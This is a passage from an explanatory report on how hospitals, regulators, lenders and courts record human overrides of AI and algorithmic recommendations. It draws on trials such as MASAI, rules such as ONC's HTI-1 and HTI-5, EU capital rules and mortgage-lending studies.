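Sweden's MASAI trial avoided that assumption by assigning women at random. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the AI group required 44% less reading work.

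*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, which add two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but the difference is too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

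Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. About two thirds of the improvement in detection came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer appearing afterwards. Finding more cancers is less valuable if they would never have caused harm. That is less likely here because the improvement appeared in invasive cancers but not in those still confined to where they began.

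MASAI gives much better evidence than PRAIM that AI-supported screening outperforms two radiologists working without AI. But MASAI introduced the risk scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so its results don't show which of them helped. Comparing its two groups also doesn't show how often a mark changed a radiologist's mind, which PRAIM's safety net recorded directly.

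Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human and AI readings separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to the joint discussion even if neither radiologist was concerned. The researchers could therefore compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a difference that could easily be chance.

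## What do patient-record systems, drafted notes and AI prescribing keep?

The breast-screening studies kept the AI's output because researchers had planned for it. Outside radiology, doctors get much of their software's advice through the hospital's patient-record system. In the United States, a federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies these systems and has some say over what they must be able to save. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programmes. By ONC's count in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had it in 2021.

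### The feedback rule

ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, sets conditions for certified software that advises clinicians (*Decision support interventions*, 2024; 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)). Among other things, the software must let users respond to advice electronically and let selected staff export the responses in a computer-readable format. The export must contain at least six items, shown here for an invented allergy warning.

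| Required item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Penicillin allergy warning |
| Action taken | Overrode |
| User feedback, if any | "Has taken amoxicillin since without a reaction" |
| User | Dr 88 |
| Date | 3 March |
| Location | Ward 4 |

A log can describe the user's action more specifically than "accepted" or "overrode". ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) says it could also record that the user viewed, declined, ignored or modified the advice. A log that separates "ignored" from "declined" partly records whether the system displayed the advice.

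The list has no patient or case identifier, so an export with only the listed fields can't be linked to what happened next. It also omits the final decision, so "overrode" doesn't show which drug the doctor prescribed, and "modified" doesn't show what the order became. A hospital could try to identify the patient from the user, date and location, but that fails if Dr 88 overrode five penicillin warnings on Ward 4 that day. Developers can add the missing fields, but the rule applies to them and not to hospitals, so a hospital can own software with an export function and never use it.

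The rule's largest gap is that its feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" tools, which apply rules that people wrote from research or guidelines, and not "predictive" ones, which use patterns learned from data. A developer must therefore make doctors' responses to a penicillin warning exportable, but need not do the same for their responses to a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

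If a hospital has kept the patient's chart and the wording of a fixed rule, it can usually work out later what warning the rule produced. Recovering a learned model's score is harder, as the University of Michigan's infection model showed.

### What logs of overridden drug alerts made possible

For many years, hospitals have logged overridden drug alerts, which are the kind of data the feedback rule covers. The outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, for example, used these logs to find out which overrides experts considered appropriate.

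Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) also tracked patients' outcomes in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. They took 2,448 overridden alerts from six intensive care units and looked for harm or potential harm from the drug afterwards. Two reviewers assessed the overrides and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. There were 2.74 harmful or potentially harmful events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones.

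At those rates, about 55 events followed the roughly 2,000 appropriate overrides, and about 74 followed the 450 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but were followed by more than half of the events. Because most overrides were appropriate, a hospital trying to prevent harm would do better to find out which alerts produce the inappropriate ones than to lower its overall override rate.

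The comparison is between overrides of different quality, so it doesn't show how patients would have fared if the doctors had accepted the alerts. It also depends on reviewers not letting the result sway their judgment of the decision. A reviewer who knows that a patient's kidneys failed may find it hard to call the dose reasonable.

None of this work is possible with the six required items alone. Researchers had to link each alert to the patient's chart, and the six items don't include the identifier needed to do that.

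### HTI-5 and the end of the AI model card

For predictive tools, HTI-1 required certified software to support 31 descriptive fields, together often called a "model card". The fields covered who built and paid for the model, its intended use, its training data, and how the developer had tested it. Developers that supplied predictive tools also had to assess and reduce those tools' risks.

No field on the card concerned an individual patient. A hospital could have a complete card and still not know how often its doctors followed the model. Two fields, on the model's validity and fairness in local data, came closer to evidence from real use, but ONC let developers mark both as unavailable.

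ONC released the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, and it was officially published on 28 October. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), the rule ends the duties to provide model cards, keep them up to date and manage the models' risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's medical AI blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

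The final rule appears to keep the feedback function. ONC's December 2025 proposal kept it, moving it from paragraph (ii)(C) to (ii)(B) because the preceding paragraph was to be deleted, and Pennic's list of what the final rule removes from the decision-support section doesn't include it. If so, hospitals will still be able to export responses to evidence-based advice after 28 December, under a duty that has applied since the start of 2025. Predictive tools, which never had a feedback requirement, will lose the model card.

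The proposal would also have dropped the certification requirements for audit logs, the records of who opened or changed an entry and when. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "audit report(s)" for removal. In the final rule, Pennic writes, ONC preserved "foundational privacy and security requirements". That helps anyone studying human review. If the software stored a risk score at 14:01, an audit log may show whether the doctor opened the chart before ordering treatment at 14:09, although it can't show that the doctor read the score.

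ONC's main argument against model cards, made in the Federal Register, was that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of their fields. It had also predicted that better choices of sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but had found no sign of those savings. Developers complained that the rules covered certified record software but not similar AI sold by many other companies.

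The complaint about unequal treatment seems fair to me from the point of view of someone reading the rule, but the argument based on lack of use is weaker.

ONC cited no count of how often people opened the cards, so little can be inferred about actual use from the lack of public evidence. Nonalgorithmic adds that the card's real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not doctors in the middle of a shift, and that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. The same post advises hospitals to write the 31 fields into their contracts and to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Keeping that record would be worthwhile even if ONC had kept the card.

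### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study in Kenya, shows how much more a clinic can learn when it stores AI output that nobody sees. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult, which checks what a clinician enters during a visit for mistakes. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a comment the clinician may read, and red for a possible safety problem the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician still makes every decision.

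The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. AI Consult ran in both groups of clinicians, but only one group had access to it. In the comparison group it ran silently, so the researchers could see which visits would have triggered a warning.

By the main part of the study, about 20% of visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red warning, compared with about 40% in the comparison group. Without the silent output, Penda would have had no figure for the comparison group and could not have told whether 20% was an improvement.

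The AI group's first entries changed too. The tool's first verdict was red in about 45% of their visits early on, and in about 35% later. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the tool pointed them out. This is welcome, but it means that their entries before a warning were no longer what they would have entered if they had never used the tool. A clinic that counted only corrections made after a warning would have missed part of the benefit.

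The colours are the tool's own ratings, however, and clinicians may only have learned to write notes that it rated well. Independent physicians therefore reviewed more than 5,000 sampled visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool everywhere at Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

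The physicians worked from the written record, so fuller notes could still explain some of the improvement. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also took part in the research. AI Consult comments on a clinician's plan and doesn't produce its own, so the study has no AI-alone result to compare with the two groups' results.

### Drafted messages and notes

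Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and AI "scribes" listen to appointments and draft the doctor's note. ONC's feedback rule doesn't require record software to keep either kind of draft beside the version the doctor signs. Whether the draft is kept depends on the software and on the hospital's agreement with the vendor.

Usage figures are the easiest to collect. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts. This figure measures how often clinicians started from a draft, but not how much of the draft reached the patient.

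For *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer doctors answer invented patient messages on their own and then edit drafts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They kept the doctors' own answers, the GPT-4 drafts and the edited drafts.

| Version | Median length |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 34 words |
| AI draft | 169 words |
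| Doctor's edit of the AI draft | 160 words |

The replies the doctors wrote without AI were about a fifth as long as the ones they edited from AI drafts, and the edited replies were closer in content to the drafts. The extra text may have helped patients, since the drafts often included more advice, but the doctors would not have written most of it themselves. Someone who had only the drafts and the edited replies would see light editing and might conclude that the doctors agreed with nearly everything.

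In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors thought that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm, and in one more they thought it could lead to death. This was a small experiment with invented patients, so it can't show how often doctors with a full inbox would catch such drafts.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly by planting errors in drafted replies. Twenty primary-care doctors handled 18 simulated messages, and four of the drafts contained a mistake. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and only one doctor addressed all four mistakes. An ordinary log would record those unchanged drafts as agreement. No group answered the same messages unaided, but presumably few doctors would have made the same mistakes on their own.

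Notes raise a further problem, because they have to be checked against what happened in the visit. Suppose a scribe writes that the patient has no chest pain and the doctor deletes the sentence. The two versions of the note show the deletion, but only the recording can show whether the scribe made the statement up or the doctor removed something the patient said. To measure its scribe's accuracy, a hospital therefore has to check a sample of notes before it deletes the recordings, or keep some recordings longer with the patients' consent.

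### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI that prescribes with less and less human review. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

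| Stage | What the physician does | What the review can show |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | How often the physician overrides the AI |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | How often the physician would have objected |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | An estimate of how often a physician would object |

From the second stage on, the AI's recommendation is also the final decision, so a reviewer's edit can't overwrite it. The company then has to record the physician's verdict and any steps taken to correct a bad prescription.

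The early stages help find common mistakes but are poor at finding rare ones. If the physician objects to none of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of objectionable ones could be as high as 3%. After 500 without an objection, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Sampling is even slower. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, finding a wrong one would take more than five weeks on average.

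Those calculations also assume that the physician would spot every error, and at each stage the physician may see the AI's choice before judging. Having physicians record their own judgment for some patients before they see the AI's choice would reduce that problem. Reviewing patients whom the AI turned away would also help, because checking only prescriptions can't reveal patients who should have received one.

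An earlier Utah pilot lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Each renewal can be partly compared with a clinician's earlier decision to prescribe the drug. But that decision may be out of date, and catching this is a main reason to review renewals.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR is a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and released a second batch in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them.

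| Per 100 requests in Texas | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved by the AI | 62 |
| Approved after human review | 84 |
| Net approvals added by reviewers | 22 |
| Still not approved | 16 |

The AI left 38 of every 100 requests unapproved, and reviewers must have approved at least 22 of those, or 58%. If reviewers also reversed some of the AI's approvals, they must have approved more than 22 of those 38 to reach the same total.

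The 58% can't be read as the AI's error rate, because an AI that doesn't approve a request may be recommending a refusal or only passing a difficult case to a person. If a cautious AI is passing cases on, one would expect people to approve a high share of them. Telling the two apart would require records of what the AI recommended in each case, not just whether it approved.

The totals don't show who was right, either. Reviewers may have overturned wrongful refusals or approved treatments that did no good. The totals also don't show whether the AI influenced the 16 remaining refusals. Those refusals are the most important cases to check because, as Nonalgorithmic notes, the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. An auditor could give a random sample of them to clinicians who don't know what the AI or the first reviewer decided.

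In the pilot's first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. They did not announce the demands. The approval figures also became public only because someone sued for them.

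## How do lenders record departures from a credit score?

Lenders classify overrides by their direction. A *low-side override* approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses one whose score is above it. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) also counts changes to a loan's terms as overrides, so it is a low-side override to charge less interest than the algorithm set.

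Of the two kinds of override, only low-side ones, where the lender approves a loan against the score's advice, produce repayment data. At the invented bank from earlier, these were the 80 approvals against the AI's advice. The 40 refusals were high-side overrides, which left the bank with only a range. Changes to the interest rate are easier to follow up because the loan is made either way, but the rate itself may affect whether the borrower can pay.

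### Europe's rule on overridden ratings

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to sort borrowers into grades, each with an estimated probability of default. Loans to borrowers in safer grades generally require less capital, so an analyst who moves a borrower to a safer grade saves the bank money even if the change is wrong.

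Article 172(3) of the regulation deals with such changes. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, quotes it in an answer to a bank's question. The article requires a bank to:

1. set out when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who approves this
2. document each override and the person responsible
3. "analyse the performance of the exposures whose assignments have been overridden" (an exposure is a loan or other sum that the bank could lose)
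4. include in that analysis an assessment of the overrides by each person responsible

Suppose a model puts 200 firms in a grade with a 4% chance of default within a year, and analysts move them all to a grade with a 2% chance. Eight defaults would match the model's estimate, and four would match the analysts'. If six firms default, they were safer than the model estimated but riskier than the analysts thought. The bank that wrote to the EBA describes the last pattern and suggests correcting for it in the yearly review of its estimates.

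Defaults are rare, so the bank would need many overrides to tell these cases apart. Six defaults among 200 firms are compatible with a true default rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Judging individual analysts is even harder. An analyst who upgraded 20 of these firms would have a 67% chance of seeing no defaults if the analysts' estimate was right and a 44% chance if the model's was, so a record with no defaults is weak evidence of good judgment.

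Ratings have one advantage over loan approvals. Many of the rated borrowers already have loans, so the bank can see what happens after a downgrade as well as after an upgrade. The comparison is less reliable if the bank responds to a downgrade by cutting the borrower's credit.

In its guidelines, the EBA also tells banks to set each grade's probability of default after taking overrides into account. If analysts wrongly upgrade weak firms, those firms' defaults then raise the estimate for the whole grade. The bank that wrote in objected that it couldn't do this for a new model, because its analysts had been correcting the old model's weaknesses and nobody could reconstruct what they would have done with the new one. As noted earlier, human decisions can't be backtested.

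The EBA replied that a bank without usable historical grades should treat the gap as a deficiency, adjust for it where possible and add a "margin of conservatism" to its estimates. Higher estimates usually require a bank to hold more capital, so poor records can cost it money. None of the medical rules described earlier creates a comparable incentive. But the margin is triggered by missing grades from *after* overrides, and a bank also needs the grades from before them to find out whether its analysts improved on the model.

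Some human judgment never appears as an override. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces the EBA guidelines' list of three ways for staff to use judgment: overriding an input, overriding the resulting grade, or filling in a qualitative variable within the model. An analyst who rates a firm's management "strong" instead of "average" might move the firm to a safer grade without overriding anything. The guidelines call for clear criteria and consistent use of them.

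The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has revised its guide to internal models to cover machine learning (ECB, 2025). According to the consultancy Management Solutions, in the guide the ECB expects banks to be able to trace and document all model inputs, including those based on human judgment. Such records would help an auditor find upgrades made through the questionnaire.

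Article 172(3) is probably the closest existing law comes to a duty to measure human review, because it requires the bank to find out how overridden cases turned out. The American rule on hospital software requires only that developers make doctors' responses exportable.

It still doesn't require any analysis of the grades that analysts accepted, so a bank could comply without checking whether its staff accept bad ratings too readily. Accepted grades also matter in law, because the EU's top court held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. High-side overrides that end in refusal are left out too, since an applicant whom the bank refuses never becomes an exposure. The bank also doesn't have to record what an analyst thought before seeing the model's grade, so the required analysis can help show whether analysts improve on the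 model but not whether the model improves their decisions.

### Mortgage reporting in the United States

American mortgage lenders send the government something close to a paired record of each application. Since 2018, Regulation C, which implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, has required lenders above a certain size to report their own decision alongside the name and result of any automated underwriting system they used. These systems, which come from organisations that buy or insure mortgages, such as Fannie Mae, estimate the risk of default and check whether the loan meets the programme's rules.

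Regulation C's definition covers only that kind of system, so a lender that builds its own AI generally doesn't have to report what the AI recommended. If a lender runs a system several times, it generally reports only the result closest in time to its final decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, decided in 2018 to leave the system's result and the applicant's credit score out of the public file to protect privacy. Outsiders can see which system a lender used but not what it recommended, so they can't calculate an override rate. The Bureau added the reporting field in 2015 under its general powers, so it could remove the field through a new rule without Congress acting.

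*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, working paper 2024, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025) used the confidential file. Its main sample has 8,975,213 applications from 2018 and 2019 for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages.

| Per 100 applications | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System did not recommend approval | 6 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
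| Lender refused | 10 | 8 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| Lender and system disagreed | 9 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| High-side overrides (approximate) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Low-side overrides (approximate) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three. Among all applicants, the two kinds of override add up to 9, and high-side overrides exceed low-side ones by 10 − 6 = 4, so high-side overrides are 6.5 and low-side ones 2.5. Most overrides are therefore refusals, so even linking every approved loan to its repayment would leave a range about 13 percentage points wide for the lenders' gain or loss in accuracy.

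"Override" is also a loose term here. Sometimes the system neither recommends a loan nor advises the lender to refuse it, and the lender examines the application by hand. A lender may also refuse a recommended loan because the house was worth less than expected or because it couldn't verify the applicant's income. In those cases the facts changed after the recommendation, and the lender may not have disagreed with the algorithm.

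### What the mortgage records show about race

The systems may not use an applicant's race or neighbourhood, so Bhutta and colleagues could separate differences already in the recommendations from those that appeared in the lenders' decisions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each group was turned down than white applicants.

| Group | If lenders had followed the system | Lenders' actual decisions | Among applicants with the same system result | Same result and similar finances |
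|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.5 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

If lenders had followed the system every time, the gap between Black and white applicants would have stayed almost the same. The last column compares people with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and deposits who applied to the same lender, and also adjusts for county and month. A study of lending in the early 1990s found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

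Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points overstates how much lenders treat Black applicants differently because of race. Their first piece of evidence is that the algorithm, which can't use race, failed to recommend Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with similar recorded finances. It must therefore have been responding to something not recorded in the file, such as the applicant's cash reserves. Such unrecorded factors explain little for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the corresponding figures were 0.0 and 0.2 points.

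They also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its decisions about white applicants. The remaining gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 at the most lenient third. Stricter lenders' loans also went bad less often, even after allowing for the borrowers' recorded finances. These results are consistent with strict lenders applying the same tough standard to everyone, with Black applicants failing it more often. They don't rule out bias, since a lender that refuses more people has more chances to refuse unfairly.

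The reasons lenders gave don't settle the matter either. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or unverifiable information. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to say that delays had forced them to redo paperwork. If loan officers gave Black applicants less help with their forms, the file would show the incomplete forms as a legitimate reason for refusal.

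The records show well where lenders depart from the algorithm, but they are poor evidence of whether lenders should. Bhutta and colleagues could not match individual applications to repayment data, so they compared loan performance lender by lender.

### Experiments on lenders' discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to adjust an algorithm's advice. The 428 lenders were companies that let business customers pay later. They used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider for raising or lowering the limit and were told to use their expertise and private information.

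Lenders with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendations than the control group did. They shifted credit between customers without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, for which the algorithm presumably had the least information. Payment got worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. Lenders may have accepted this deliberately in exchange for more orders, because orders rose much more for those with the slider.

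The platform did not save the slider adjustments. The researchers had to infer them by comparing the recommended limit with the amount each customer owed, and the average difference across the sample was 62%. Saving each original limit beside the adjusted one would have let them check which changes paid off. (Costello also served on the platform's advisory board.)

Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private information explains the results. Lenders made their extra adjustments mostly for newer clients, whom they'd had less time to learn about. The slider may instead have worked by drawing attention to the credit limits. Costello and colleagues had already argued that lenders investigate new clients closely while the algorithm has little data on them. This is plausible but hard to check without the lenders' reasons for each change.

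*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares human underwriters with a machine that replaced them. From 2013, a large American car-loan company randomly assigned each application to either an automated system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the loan | 26.4% | 29.1% |
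| Share of loans that defaulted | about 23.5% | about 21.9% |
| Interest rate | | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Part of the difference seems to come from incentives. The company competed with other lenders for each loan, and it restricted risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below 125%, on terms that would help them win the business. Those loans were about 8 percentage points more likely to default within three years than the machine's loans in the same range. *Rise of the Machines*, in the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did worse on risky and complicated ones.

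Discretion helped with the least transparent customers in Costello's experiment but did the most harm with the hardest cases in the car-loan trial. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the settings differed. Costello's lenders dealt regularly with their customers and could still see the algorithm's score, while the car-loan underwriters competed for loans through dealers and made decisions in place of the machine. No application in the car-loan trial had both a machine recommendation and a human decision, so the trial cannot be used to measure overrides. It compares AI-alone with human-alone, and only on the 7% of applications that became loans.

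In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that the value of review depends partly on what reviewers think their job is, so a lender should log changes to its instructions to loan officers as well as changes to its software.

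*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a financial technology company whose officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to the discussion slides *AI-assisted Lending*, the researchers could sort the officers' comments into types, such as family support, referrals or an explanation of a lawsuit, because the company's records included them.

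### American guidance and how long records last

In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 and in place for 15 years, American bank supervisors told banks to go beyond counting overrides by examining why staff overrode a model and tracking how those cases turned out. The guidance treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. This is a sensible use of the data, although it evaluates the model more than the reviewer.

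The supervisors withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what went with it, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. That bulletin, the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), had told bank managers to revalidate their scoring models regularly and review tracking reports. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

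The replacement takes a "risk-based" approach, and the FDIC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). It covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It would therefore cover a model that scores applicants but not a generative tool that drafts the loan officer's assessment, even though the drafting tool's original output is easier to lose.

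Informal rules can also shape what banks do. According to an undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline, examiners are said to look for possible discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores, though no written procedure sets that threshold. A bank trying to stay under 10% could end up discouraging good overrides along with bad ones.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. For many business loans the period is 12 months. An AI recommendation that an officer relied on should fall under this rule, but a lender might argue that it never "used" a recommendation that nobody opened.

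Twenty-five months is also short compared with the life of a loan. Just below the 125% line in the car-loan experiment, the difference in defaults between human and machine loans was close to zero after 12 months, about 4 points after 24 and about 8 after 36. A lender will normally still have the payment history after three years, but if it has deleted the recommendation, it can't tell which loans were overrides.

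## What do courts and probation services record when they depart from a risk score?

Courts face the same selective labels problem as lenders, but many assign cases to judges roughly at random, which helps researchers estimate the missing outcomes.

### From score to recommendation to order

Most court risk tools add up points for facts such as age and past convictions, and a separate rule turns the total into a recommendation. The table compares the bail system in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their trial, with two other systems. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies one in a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies the other, felony sentencing in Virginia.

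| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city | Virginia (nonviolent crimes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Missed court, new crime, new violent crime | Missed court, new crime | New felony conviction |
| Possible recommendations | Signed promise or cash bail | Release, release with check-ins, or detention | An alternative to jail or prison, if the score is low |
| Other advice on file | | A pretrial officer may suggest overriding the tool | The range set by sentencing guidelines |
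| What researchers counted as the decision | Whether the judge required cash bail | Whether the defendant got out | The sentence |

The rule that turns a score into a recommendation involves a policy choice. Virginia wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so its Sentencing Commission set the cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest risk. A judge can accept the score but disagree with the cut-off, so a court needs to record the score and the recommendation separately.

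The judge's order also doesn't always determine whether the defendant is released. In Dane County, some people pay their cash bail and go home, while some who sign a promise stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wants them held. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained. So if the tool recommended release and the judge set a bail that seemed affordable but wasn't, the data show a harsh override that the judge may not have intended.

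### What the Dane County judge did with the advice

In the Dane County trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases when the recommendation was hidden, and in 232 of 948 when the judge could see it.

| The tool recommended | Cash bail when the judge didn't see the advice | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
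| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The tool's advice made the judge tougher on people it rated as risky and easier on the rest. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so a county that tracked only its total use of cash bail would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The shift did not make the decisions significantly more accurate, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. They also found no clear sign that seeing the tool's advice helped the judge pick the right recommendations to override.

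Following the tool every time would have led to more needless cash bail, meaning cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signed promise. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with releasing someone on a promise who then offends or misses court. The judge clearly does better on new violent crime even if a needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as the other error, but clearly does better on missed court dates only if it is at least 1.63 times as bad. The evidence that the judge beats the tool on missed court dates is therefore weaker than the paper's introduction suggests, because the detailed results are inconclusive when the two errors are weighted equally.

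The researchers also found that, with new crime as the outcome, showing the judge the recommendation would be worthwhile only for defendants with fairly high scores on the first two risks and a warning for violence. Even then, showing it would cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

These findings come from interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review still relies on the same cases. The full data could change the findings, particularly for violent crime, which only 5% of the defendants went on to commit.

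### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The mid-Atlantic study has far more cases, 37,855 between October 2016 and March 2020, but the judges saw the recommendation in all of them. The data can therefore show whether the judges' decisions were better than the tool's recommendations, but not whether seeing the recommendations improved those decisions.

Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers obtained those reports, so, unusually, they could see most of what a judge had known: the scores, the recommendation, the facts behind them, and details the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or a full description of the charges.

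The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%. Some of these overrides began with a pretrial officer, who had already suggested overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain someone. Comparing only the algorithm's recommendation with the judge's decision would attribute the officer's suggestion to the judge.

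Worst-case bounds like those in the loan example would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers could narrow that range considerably because chance assignment gave judges working the same shifts similar mixes of defendants.

An invented example shows how. Suppose 83% of defendants score below a certain cut-off.

1. Among these low scorers, one judge releases 80%, and 12% of the people released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, and the figure is 13%.
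2. Extending that line to a judge who releases all the low scorers gives about 14%. This is the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone below the cut-off.
3. A third judge also releases 83% of defendants, though not the same ones, and 17% of them miss court or are arrested again. This judge did 3 percentage points worse than the algorithm while releasing just as many people.

In general, the researchers calculated

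$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

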